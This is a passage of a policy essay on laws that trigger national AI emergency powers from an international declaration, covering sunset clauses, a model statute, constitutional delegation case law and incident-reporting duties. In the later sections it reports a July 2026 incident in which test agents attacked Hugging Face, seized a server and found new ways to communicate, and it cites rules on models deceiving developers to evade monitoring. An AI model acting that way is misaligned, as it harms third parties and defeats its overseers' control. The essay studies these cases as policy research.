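The powers should not last as long as the international declaration, though that would be the simplest rule, because a declaration can stay in force for years. The WHO declared the international spread of polio a PHEIC on 5 May 2014 and asked for a reassessment every three months, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*. The emergency continues more than 12 years later, and the WHO still calls its advice to governments "temporary recommendations". TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a British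 page of advice for travellers and health workers, records the 46th meeting of the Emergency Committee on 30 September 2026.

All of this is proper. The latest statement changed the polio status of 21 countries and territories, and the WHO has good reasons to keep attention on a disease it hopes to eradicate. But if a national law had granted special powers "while a PHEIC is in force", the government would have had them continuously since May 2014.

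A law that requires more than an international declaration can still go wrong if it doesn't tie the powers to a particular event. One of the two alternative grounds for Germany's epidemic finding requires both a PHEIC and a threat that a dangerous disease will enter the country, but the act doesn't expressly say that both must concern the same disease. Read literally, it lets the WHO's polio declaration satisfy the PHEIC requirement for any disease. A court would probably require the diseases to match, but an AI statute could avoid the question by limiting the powers to the event named in the declaration.

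The end of an emergency also needs a clear date. The statement on the polio committee's May 2026 meeting appeared only on 25 August. If national powers ended only when such a statement appeared, companies could spend weeks under an order that the experts had already found unnecessary.

Germany's response to COVID-19 shows how a national end date can work. The original law, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2020), the federal law gazette, required the Bundestag to lift its finding of an epidemic situation once the conditions no longer held, but set no date on which the finding would lapse automatically. Under a later act, the finding ended unless the Bundestag renewed it within three months, as PTA IN LOVE's *Ende der epidemischen Lage* explains. The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Bekanntmachung des Beschlusses des Deutschen Bundestages über die Feststellung des Fortbestehens* (2021)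 lists votes to continue it on 18 November 2020 and on 4 March, 11 June and 25 August 2021. The Bundestag did not renew it again, and the finding lapsed on 25 November 2021.

The WHO ended the COVID-19 PHEIC on 5 May 2023, more than 39 months after declaring it (Fletcher, 2023, *BREAKING! WHO Declares End to COVID-19 Global Health Emergency*). If the German powers had lasted until the PHEIC ended, the government would have kept them for another 17 months.

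The finding lapsed although Germany was recording more than 50,000 new cases a day, Das Parlament reported. The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, who were about to form a government, wanted narrower powers. The Bundestag's *Folgeregelungen anlässlich der Aufhebung der epidemischen Lage beraten* (2021) describes their bill, which listed measures such as masks, distancing and proof of vaccination that authorities could use without the finding until 19 March 2022. The Christian Democrats wanted to renew the finding, and their parliamentary leader, Ralph Brinkhaus, called letting it expire a denial of reality.

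The amending act also made the end of the powers more gradual. The text published by the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit (2021) allowed certain measures already in force by 25 November to continue until 15 December. State parliaments could apply wider powers in their own territory for three months at a time.

Whether this succeeded depends on what a sunset clause (a provision that ends a power on a fixed date unless it is renewed) is meant to achieve. It did not end the restrictions. A member of the far-right AfD complained of false labelling and had some justification, because many of the rules continued under another heading. Some of the health ministry's regulations on medical supplies could stay in force until the end of 2023, nearly eight months after the PHEIC ended. The deadline did make politicians say which measures they still wanted and defend them in public. That seems worth having,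 even though it forced the debate while infections were rising.

National end dates would also help the declaring body decide when to end an emergency based on the danger alone. In May 2023, the COVID-19 committee had to consider how ending the emergency would affect vaccines and tests that the WHO had listed for emergency use (WHO, 2023). The Director-General kept the listing procedure open, so access did not depend on the PHEIC. If dozens of national AI laws stopped applying when a declaration ended, governments that still wanted their powers would press the body to prolong it.

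### Renewal and review

IFRC Disaster Law's *Guidance on Law and Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response* draws on a mapping of COVID-19 emergency decrees in 113 countries and a closer look at 32. It recommends that an emergency end automatically after a set period unless extended. The law should cap the length of each extension and either the number of extensions or the total duration. Wherever possible, the legislature should have to approve the declaration and any extension, and it should be able to end the emergency early.

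The right period depends on how much the measure costs. Germany's three months would be far too long for a compute pause. At the 300 units a day assumed above, a pause triggered by a false alarm would waste 27,000 units over 90 days, compared with 900 if the government cancelled it after three days. Seven days seems closer to right for a pause, and a month would be tolerable for a reporting duty.

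Renewal can become routine, particularly when a majority supports the government and nobody wants to be blamed for ending the powers too soon. A cap on the total duration prevents this better than repeated votes. If the danger outlasts the cap, parliament can pass a new act, which the Bundestag did within a day in March 2020. The cap must also cover repeated declarations about the same event, or a new declaration would restart the time limit.

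A sunset clause could also end the powers when the country most needs them, because an AI emergency could disrupt the communications that members of parliament need to meet and vote. The words "wherever possible" in the IFRC's guidance allow for this. A statute could let a small standing committee extend the powers once, for a short period, if parliament cannot meet, and require a full vote as soon as parliament can.

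Courts are a separate check. The IFRC recommends that affected people be able to challenge the emergency itself, any extension and the individual measures, and that courts be able to order compensation. A ruling that takes a month comes too late to stop a seven-day order, so the statute also needs a deadline for the court. Judges would also need independent technical advice, since otherwise the only experts they heard from would work for the developer or the government.

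Germany's act required independent experts, half chosen by the government and half by the Bundestag, to evaluate its pandemic rules. The deadline was 30 June 2022, seven months after the finding lapsed. That was too late to affect this epidemic, though the evaluation was useful for the next one. An AI law could require a short public report before the first renewal vote and leave the full evaluation for later.

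### Compensation and restart

Compensation changes who pays for a false alarm but does not reduce the total cost to society. Without it, a developer that had nothing to do with the emergency bears the loss from a pause that protects everyone else. Compensation also gives the government a reason to cancel a mistaken order quickly, which reduces *r* in the calculation. But the government may also be tempted to cancel a sound order too early because the bill is growing.

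The statute should deny compensation to companies whose own conduct contributed to the event. Otherwise a developer that let a dangerous system escape could claim compensation for the time it spent shut down. It may take months to establish who was responsible, so the government could make provisional payments and later recover them from any company found responsible. Compensation should not depend on proof that the declaration was mistaken, because a company that stops its machines in response to a reasonable alarm loses the same amount whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

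The last problem is how to restart. If every developer resumes at once, any fault the pause was meant to contain may return. A staged restart would first bring back services that hospitals or banks depend on, then smaller training runs under monitoring, and finally the largest ones. Each stage should begin automatically after a day or two unless the regulator finds a specific problem, because an official who has to approve every step could prolong the pause indefinitely. Comparable developers should be able to restart together, because a week's head start would be valuable and people would suspect favouritism even if the reason for it was technical.

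### A model clause

The clause below combines automatic reporting with national decisions about heavier measures. The time limits are judgments, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

> 1. A company that develops frontier models must start reporting to the regulator one hour after the Declaring Body publishes an international AI emergency declaration.

Reporting starts without a minister's decision because its break-even probability is so low. Another part of the act would list what to report. The word "publishes" ties the clause to a moment that everyone can check, and the hour gives companies time to confirm that the declaration is genuine.

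> 2. While the declaration is in force, the minister may issue an order restricting access to a model or pausing computing if the declared event threatens this country and the order is likely to reduce the threat. If the minister is unavailable, the next official on a published list may act.

Under this clause, the powers cannot start without the declaration, but the declaration alone does not start them. The act should therefore leave existing domestic emergency powers unchanged, because otherwise it would give the declaring body a veto over them. The phrase "the declared event" stops the minister from using the declaration of one emergency to deal with another. The list of officials follows the IFRC's advice that a law should specify who acts when the usual person cannot. The clause names only access restrictions and pauses, so the minister cannot invent other measures.

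> 3. The minister or parliament may cancel the reporting duty or an order at any time and must publish the reasons within a day.

This right to cancel has no deadline, because evidence of a false alarm may take more than three days to appear. The duty to give reasons should make a minister hesitate before cancelling a sound measure as a favour to a company.

> 4. A declaration must state the criteria it is based on. It has effect under this Act only if it meets the criteria that applied to this country when the Act took effect. A later change to the criteria applies under this Act from 60 days after the minister reports it to parliament, unless parliament objects.

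This definition can change, subject to a check. Companies need to know within the hour whether they must report, so the declaration must specify which version of the criteria it satisfies.

> 5. If the Declaring Body changes its name, this Act applies to it under the new name. If another body replaces it, or this country leaves it, declarations by the old or new body start only the reporting duty. After one year, such declarations have no effect unless parliament has approved the new arrangement.

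Reporting continues through the year because losing the warnings would probably do more harm than acting on a few poor ones. A minister who wanted a pause during that year would have to use domestic powers or ask parliament.

> 6. The reporting duty ends after 30 days and an order ends after seven days, or when the declaration ends if that is sooner. Parliament may renew either for further periods of the same length, up to a total of 180 days for the duty and 28 days for an order. A new declaration about the same event does not restart the count.

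The powers end when the international body ends its declaration or after four weeks, whichever comes first, so a declaration that lasted 12 years would not prolong them. Four weeks may be too short for a pause in a real catastrophe, but parliament would have had that time to write a better law with more information.

> 7. A court must decide a challenge to an order within 72 hours. If a company did not contribute to the event, the state must compensate it for its losses after the third day of an order.

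The order remains in force while the court considers it, as in German epidemic law. The three days without compensation are a compromise. They let a government act on an early warning without worrying about the cost, but some innocent companies lose money.

> 8. When an order ends, the minister may require companies to restart in stages over no more than ten days.

The limit is there because a slow restart is effectively a pause. It applies even if the court or parliament has ended the order, so a cautious legislature might want to exclude those cases.

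> 9. This Act expires after five years unless parliament renews it.

Within five years, the declaring body may have declared some emergencies. If so, Parliament could replace the guesses about *p* with evidence of how often those declarations were justified and how long the government took to respond.

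## Constitutional limits on using an international trigger

Under the first part of the model clause, companies must start reporting when an international body publishes a declaration, even if no official in their own country agrees. Some constitutions may not allow this. Legislatures have long passed laws that take effect only if a certain event happens, but here an international body decides whether it has happened. The national legislature has still made the law if that body only establishes a fact, but if the body also decides what people must do, it is making law for voters who cannot remove it.

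### American laws that wait for an event

In 1809 the United States banned imports from Britain and France, which were at war and were interfering with American shipping. The ban expired in May 1810, and Congress replaced it with a conditional one. If either country stopped violating America's neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the second country. The president had to proclaim that the first country had stopped, and James Madison did so for France on 2 November. The brig *Aurora* left Liverpool in December and reached New Orleans in February 1811, just after the three months ran out, and officials seized its cargo.

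In *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813), the cargo owner's lawyer argued that Congress had transferred its legislative power to the president. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the seizure of the cargo. It saw no reason why Congress should not revive a law conditionally as well as outright.

The episode is also an early example of false alarms. In April 1809 Madison proclaimed that Britain had met the condition for lifting the first ban, but he had to revoke the proclamation when the British government disowned its envoy's agreement. The 1810 proclamation relied on a promise that France did not fully keep.

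Congress left more to the president's judgment in the Tariff Act of 1890. Sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides could enter duty-free, but on finding that an exporting country's duties on American goods were "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", the president had to suspend the exemption for that country. Importers challenged this in *Field v. Clark* (1892), but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that Congress itself had set the duties that would follow a suspension, including three cents a pound on coffee and ten on tea. The Court also listed similar laws from nearly a century. One, from 1874, let the president suspend the powers of American consular courts in Egypt on receiving satisfactory information that new local tribunals would treat Americans fairly.

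By 1922 Congress was letting the president change tariff rates to equalise production costs at home and abroad. An importer sued after being charged six cents a pound on barium dioxide instead of four. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the higher duty in *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). It set the test that American courts still use, which is whether Congress has laid down an "intelligible principle" that the person using the power must follow.

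These cases strongly support a clause that lets a minister act after an international declaration. They give much less support to fully automatic activation, because in all of them an American official determined whether the triggering condition had been met. The 1874 law depended on a foreign government's actions, but the president decided whether those actions had occurred.

### The current test for delegation

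The intelligible-principle test is easy to pass. The Harvard Law Review's case comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and notes that the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both in 1935.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), based on forecasts from a private non-profit company. The group Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given away its power to the FCC, and that the FCC had given its own to the company. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It held that Congress had done enough by making clear the general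 policy and the limits of the FCC's authority. It added that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole national economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter. An AI law would therefore need to say much more about when officials may impose a compute pause than about when they may ask for reports.

The ruling on the private company is more useful for an international trigger. The Court contrasted two cases about coal. In 1936 it had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of producers only propose prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. The FCC's arrangement resembled the second. Although the FCC rarely changed the company's forecasts, they could not take effect without the agency's "say-so, regardless of how freely given".

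The Court's answer to an objection about the FCC's rules makes it harder to defend a clause that starts a measure automatically and gives the government 72 hours to cancel it. Under those rules, the rate is "deemed approved" 14 days after publication if the agency does nothing. Consumers' Research argued that the company's figures could therefore become law without any action by the agency. The Court answered that the FCC had already reviewed the figures, set the rate and published it before the 14 days began. With an international declaration, the government would have made no such earlier decision, so its failure to cancel the measure within 72 hours would be the only approval.

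The comparison is imperfect because an international body is not a private company. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating power to private parties. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence could help or hurt an AI law. He thought courts should be more lenient about delegation in foreign policy and national security, but he was troubled by powerful officials whom the president cannot dismiss, because voters can hold nobody responsible for their decisions. That concern applies even more strongly to the head of an international body.

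### The ozone case

The closest American precedent on international decisions comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It banned the pesticide methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that its member states agreed were critical. The US Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant exemptions "to the extent consistent with" the treaty.

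In March 2004 the treaty's members agreed that the United States could use 8,942 tonnes the following year. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Countries were also supposed to consider available stocks and take all feasible steps to reduce use. The EPA allowed the maximum, although American stocks were apparently at least as large as the whole allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

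In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases about government agencies, ruled against the NRDC. It held that decisions by the treaty's members were not "law" under the Clean Air Act, so a court could not enforce them against the EPA. If they were law, it reasoned, Congress would either have delegated lawmaking to an international body or have allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges avoided this constitutional problem by reading the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation. They reasoned that if members of a treaty to save fuel later agreed to a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think the agreement had changed American traffic law.

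International lawyers quickly began discussing the constitutional passage, as Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) recounts. But the court did not hold that such a delegation is unconstitutional. The case note *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) classes the court's remarks on this question as dicta, which are not binding. Judge Harry Edwards also stressed in a concurring opinion how narrow the holding was.

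An AI statute would differ from the Clean Air Act in two ways. First, it would name the declaration expressly, so a court could not easily read the declaration as a mere political commitment and would have to face the constitutional question that the D.C. Circuit avoided. Second, the statute would be easier to defend, because the declaration would only find that an emergency exists, whereas the ozone decisions set quantities and conditions that the treaty had left blank. If Congress had already written down what companies must report and for how long, the declaration would be more like the event in the *Aurora* case than like the imaginary speed limit.

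This is a reason not to let the declaring body decide what the measures require. A clause requiring companies to "comply with any measures the Declaring Body recommends" would be at serious risk of being struck down in the United States. Definitions that can change after a law is passed carry some of the same risk. Congress defined the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that its members adopt later, but tied the methyl bromide phase-out to the treaty's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.

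### What the tariff ruling means for emergency laws

Even when an American official makes the decision, the statute must authorise the particular measure. In 2025, President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The act lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency but does not mention tariffs.

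On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The majority noted that Congress names duties expressly when it delegates tariff powers, and that no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the statute's almost fifty years.

The six disagreed about why this was so clear. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive uses a power of great economic and political significance. Roberts rejected an exception for emergency statutes, repeating a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies declared under IEEPA are still in force, including one declared more than four decades ago over the Iranian hostage crisis.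 Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. No majority therefore applied the doctrine to emergency laws, although The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) finds nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest he would have decided the case differently without it.

The ruling makes it risky to base a compute pause on general words such as "regulate" or "take necessary measures". A pause might still fare better in court than a tariff, because tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, while a temporary ban on some transactions is closer to what IEEPA plainly allows. Economic importance alone may also not be enough to trigger the doctrine, since a majority of the justices require something more, according to an analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment. But months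 of litigation over the meaning of one verb would defeat a government's attempt to stop work at several of the country's largest companies within a day.

It is safer to copy the older tariff laws, which name the power they grant and limit it. One caps a temporary import surcharge at 15% and 150 days. The order in the model clause meets this standard fairly well because the clause names access restrictions and compute pauses and limits how long they last.

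The model clause's provision letting parliament cancel a measure would also not work in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law. The president can veto that law, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The same obstacle applies to the 60-day period in which parliament can object to new criteria. An American version should therefore require Congress to approve any significant change and rely on automatic expiry to end a measure that the president wants to keep.

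### Britain

The British Parliament can give an international decision automatic effect. The danger is that ministers do so without clear authority, as happened in *Ahmed v HM Treasury* (2010).

The United Nations Act 1946 allowed the British government to make orders that were "necessary or expedient" for carrying out certain Security Council decisions. The government used this power to set up two asset-freezing schemes without a vote in Parliament. One allowed the Treasury to freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The other automatically froze the assets of anyone the UN had listed for links to al-Qaida or the Taliban. Several men whose assets were frozen had to ask the Treasury for permission to meet ordinary expenses.

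The UK Supreme Court found both schemes unlawful. The first covered everyone under suspicion, which went further than the Security Council's requirement to freeze the assets of people who commit or support terrorism. The second gave listed people no effective way to challenge their listing in court. Only clear words in an act of Parliament could authorise such serious interference with basic rights, and the 1946 act's phrase "necessary or expedient" was too vague. Lord Brown dissented on the second scheme because he thought the act existed precisely to let Britain carry out decisions of this kind.

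Parliament restored the first scheme two weeks later with a temporary act. The Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 now gives UN listings automatic effect, and it lets a listed person ask the government to seek their removal from the UN list and challenge a refusal in court. Parliament could therefore make AI emergency powers activate automatically by writing the link into the act itself and providing a remedy. If a minister created the same link under a general power, a court could strike it down, possibly during an emergency.

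### The European Union

The EU's courts reached a similar result in a case about Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The UN added Kadi to its sanctions list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets without giving him any reasons or evidence. A lower EU court held in 2005 that it could hardly review the freeze, because the EU was carrying out a Security Council decision.

The European Court of Justice overturned that judgment in September 2008. It held that EU judges must fully review an EU measure that puts a Security Council decision into effect, though it did not claim to review the decision itself. It found that the freeze had violated Kadi's rights to a defence, to judicial protection and to property, but left it in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure. The Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on the list.

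Kadi sued again and won in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice confirmed the result and explained that at least one of the stated reasons must have a sufficiently solid factual basis. The UN had removed him from its list in October 2012, after 11 years.

These judgments still allow a fast or automatic measure. The court accepted that authorities could freeze assets before giving reasons, since a warning would let the owner move the money, but they must provide reasons and some evidence afterward. An order to withdraw one company's model would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge in the EU if the declaring body kept all its evidence secret. The body would need to agree in advance to share enough evidence with the courts, which may be difficult when the evidence comes from an intelligence agency or exposes a flaw that others could exploit. A reporting duty for all frontier developers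 would be easier to defend because it would not involve accusing anyone.

### Germany

Under German constitutional law, parliament, not the executive, must decide matters that are essential to people's basic rights. The Federal Constitutional Court applied this rule in 1978 to a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. It held that the decision to permit nuclear power was essential, and that parliament had made it in the Atomic Energy Act. The Act could require precautions that matched the "state of science and technology" instead of setting detailed safety requirements, because a fixed technical rule would soon be out of date. The ruling is helpful for an AI law, whose technical criteria would have to change for the same reason.

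The court is stricter about punishment. In 2016 it struck down a penalty in a beef-labelling law because the law let a ministry choose which breaches of EU rules were crimes. If breaking an AI order is to be a crime, the German parliament should define the offence in the law rather than refer to whatever an international body may later require.

In April 2021 Germany made some COVID-19 restrictions almost fully automatic. When a district's seven-day total of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, a night-time curfew and limits on private meetings took effect there two days later, without any official having to order them. The Constitutional Court upheld these rules that November. Parliament had chosen the threshold and the measures, and had limited the scheme to about ten weeks.

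The court accepted automatic restrictions far more intrusive than a reporting duty. But the figures came from Germany's own public health institute, and relying on a foreign body's judgment would be a bigger step. The Basic Law allows parliament to transfer sovereign powers to international institutions by statute, so parliament may be able to take that step if it does so openly. The case also shows a practical weakness of automatic rules. There was no official order for an ordinary court to suspend, and the ruling came almost five months after the curfews had expired.

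### Accountability and commitment

A dispute about whether states should give such power to international bodies at all underlies these cases. In *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008), law professor Curtis Bradley and political scientist Judith Kelley offered a way to compare cases. They define international delegation as a grant of authority by two or more states to an international body to make decisions or take actions. How much the states give up depends partly on whether the body's decisions are binding and how independent it is of its members.

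By that measure, a non-binding AI declaration delegates little power. But each legislature can enlarge the delegation by attaching domestic consequences to the declaration. A country that ties a compute pause to it has delegated far more than one that ties only a reporting duty, even though both belong to the same body and accepted the same treaty.

Critics worry most about accountability. Voters can punish a government whose minister orders a needless pause, but if an international committee starts the pause, the minister can blame the committee, whose members no voter chose. Julian Ku, whom the D.C. Circuit cited in the ozone case, warned in 2000 that delegations to international organisations strained the American constitutional system. As a remedy, Bradley proposed in 2003 that courts presume international decisions have no direct effect at home until Congress or the president acts on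 them. The D.C. Circuit took much the same approach three years later.

Edward Swaine, whom the court also cited, was more favourable in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004). He took the loss of accountability seriously, but argued that giving authority to an international body can also disperse power, which is one of the aims of the separation of powers. An international delegation puts some power out of the president's reach, unlike an ordinary delegation, which adds to the president's power.

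The other main argument in favour is *credible commitment*. A government may sincerely promise to pause AI training in an emergency, then change its mind when the emergency comes and its own companies would lose money. Other governments know this, so they trust the promise less. They have more reason to trust it if the pause starts without the government's consent.

The accountability objection seems stronger for a compute pause, which could put people out of work on the decision of officials they cannot vote out. The commitment is also limited, because the time needed to repeal the link may hold a government to its promise for a week or two, but not for months. A reporting duty reduces accountability only slightly, because parliament has decided in advance exactly what companies must do.

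### The confirming finding

The usual way to reduce the constitutional risk is to require a *confirming finding*, a short written decision by a national official that the conditions in the statute are met. The international declaration then serves as evidence, and the official's decision activates the measure. An AI law with this requirement resembles the law in *The Brig Aurora*, where the president's proclamation confirmed what France had done.

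The finding also means that two authorities must agree before the powers begin, which guards against invented emergencies. Villarreal warns, though, that informal power can defeat such a safeguard even when everyone follows the formal steps. If the official would never dare to disagree with the declaring body or the president, the finding adds little protection.

An American version of the reporting clause could read:

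> Within two hours of the publication of a declaration, the Secretary must decide whether it is genuine and whether the event it describes meets the definition in this Act. If the Secretary finds that both are true, the reporting duty begins when the Secretary publishes that finding.

The word "must" requires the Secretary to look at the declaration, and Congress wrote the definition. *Field v. Clark* supports this design, since the president there had to suspend the exemption after making the required finding. The president should be able to dismiss the official, to answer Kavanaugh's concern about accountability. If the Secretary does nothing, the reporting duty does not begin, because the FCC case casts doubt on approval by silence.

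A two-hour delay does little harm. On the invented figures used earlier for a reporting duty, it loses 0.75 units when the alarm is sound, while acting on a false alarm wastes three. If the official caught every false alarm, a two-hour check would be worthwhile as long as fewer than 80% of alarms were sound, and a day-long check only if fewer than 25% were. But nobody could catch every false alarm in two hours. The official would mostly notice forgeries, declarations about the wrong kind of event and obvious errors of fact.

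The more serious drawback is that the official may be asleep, unreachable or unwilling. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only hours, so a finding that waited for the next working day could easily come too late. A rota of deputies with full authority to sign would solve most of that problem, but not if the government had told them all to refuse in order to protect a favoured domestic company. A court could order the official to make a decision, but probably not the same night, and in a country that requires a confirming finding, nobody else could bring the duty into force.

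Britain could reasonably accept the automatic reporting clause as it stands, and perhaps Germany could too. In the United States, the confirming finding is probably worth the delay. Without it, a company that thought the duty unconstitutional might refuse to report and go to court, which would take far longer than two hours.

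## Reporting duties and restrictions on model access

A reporting duty that begins within hours of a declaration is useful only if it gives governments information they would not otherwise receive. In California and the European Union, developers of frontier models must already report some incidents.

### Existing reporting duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* records. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If the incident presents an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill.

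The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

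A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe in much the same way, as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster. It notes that the top tier of China's disaster relief plan has a similar threshold.

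The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Since August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents without undue delay. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. One death can be enough for a report, as can serious harm to health, property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed but Meta has not, gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

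The main weakness of these duties is that most begin only after someone has been harmed. Under SB 53, the only exception is when a model deceives its developer. If a model helped someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 20 people, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report, because the attack fell short of the catastrophic threshold. The European rule on cybersecurity breaches is better in this respect, since it covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

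The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so SB 53 would cover the incident only if they had deceived OpenAI. OpenAI could dispute that the law applies, because the agents were taking a test that prompted them to attack computer systems, although the test was not designed to make them deceive the company.

The 15-day deadline is also too long. If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' seizure of an internal server, which it dealt with on 4 July, the report could have arrived as late as 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. With a 24-hour deadline, it would have arrived by 5 July, three days before the agents found a new way to communicate.

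### A 24-hour rule that includes near misses

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a 24-hour reporting deadline for the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. After release, any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

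For example, a company might claim that its model can't help a technically skilled user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. If the company then discovers a user doing that with the model's help, it has to report this even if no attack succeeded. The rule therefore covers near misses without listing every possible one. Ortega, of the safety lab Apollo Research, argues that American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research also combine clear criteria with the reporting of near misses.

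A government agency could then coordinate emergency containment and investigate the cause. It would have extensive access to test the model from the outside, some access to its internal workings, and access to the relevant documents. If it found a weakness at one developer, it could also require every relevant developer to fix it.

The definition gives companies an incentive to make vague claims, because an event can hardly weaken a claim with little content. Somebody outside the company would have to check each national security case before release. The proposal also covers only models that the public can already use, which would have excluded OpenAI's internal tests in July. However, Ortega notes that companies could write national security cases for internal use too.

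Near-miss reporting should probably be a permanent duty, because the declaring body needs such reports before it can recognise an emergency.

### What a declaration could add

All these duties begin when a company notices that something has gone wrong with its own model. On 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so even a one-hour deadline would not have made it report the attack that day.

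After a declaration, a government could ask every developer at once whether its logs show any of its systems contacting specific addresses or using specific stolen credentials. (Logs are automatic records of what a system did, such as the commands an agent ran.) The company responsible might then discover that its own system was involved. This is the most useful thing an emergency reporting duty could add, but it works only if the declaration includes technical details that companies can search for.

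The sequence below would fit the first part of the model clause, under which reporting starts an hour after publication. The later deadlines are judgments that a regulator might need to adjust after an exercise or a real alarm.

| Time after the declaration | What the company must do | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Name a contact and stop deleting logs | This costs very little, and nobody can recover deleted logs |
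| 6 hours | Search for the technical signs in the declaration and answer "yes", "no" or "not yet known" | The developer responsible may not know that it is responsible |
| 24 hours | Report near misses of the same kind from the past 30 days | Several companies may have the same weakness |
| When an official asks in writing | Hand over relevant logs or let investigators test the model | Logs contain customers' data and trade secrets, so an official should have to justify the request |

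The first three steps could activate automatically. Compelled access to logs should require a national decision because it is much more intrusive and a government could misuse it against a company it dislikes. Preserving the logs from the first hour keeps the evidence available even if that decision takes a day.

Early reports will often be wrong. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the first account of the July incident described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Investigators did not report until five weeks later that hundreds of agents had taken part. A statute should therefore let companies correct an honest early report without penalty, because otherwise their lawyers will advise them to answer "not yet known" for as long as possible.

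The statute must also let the regulator share what it learns. California's SB 53, as drafted, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. That makes companies more willing to be frank, but a report that only one regulator sees doesn't help the other countries affected. An emergency law could allow regulators to send reports to the declaring body and to one another while keeping them from the public. Reports could still leak, and one that explained how to repeat an attack could be dangerous.

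### Powers proposed for British officials

In a September 2025 report, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, argued that British officials lacked the powers to respond to an AI-enabled disaster, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. According to TIME, its 34 proposals included powers to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Companies would also have to report serious AI security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises.

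Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, feared that ministers who needed to act within hours would pull levers that were "not really attached to anything". He told TIME that the existing legislation was 20 or 50 years old and that nobody had intended it for this kind of technology. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make wide emergency regulations, which might cover an AI model. But the asset-freezing case of 2010 shows the danger of relying on general words to impose a serious restriction, and a company might challenge the regulations just when the government needed it to comply.

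The proposals assume that Britain will not control which models foreign companies build. Shaffer Shane expected more dangerous models to be in wider use than would be ideal, and wanted the government to prepare for the consequences instead of regulating the models. The proposals are therefore a fairly good template for other countries that use frontier models but make few of them. As TIME describes them, they do not depend on an international finding. The government has since declined to take an emergency shutdown power.

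### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

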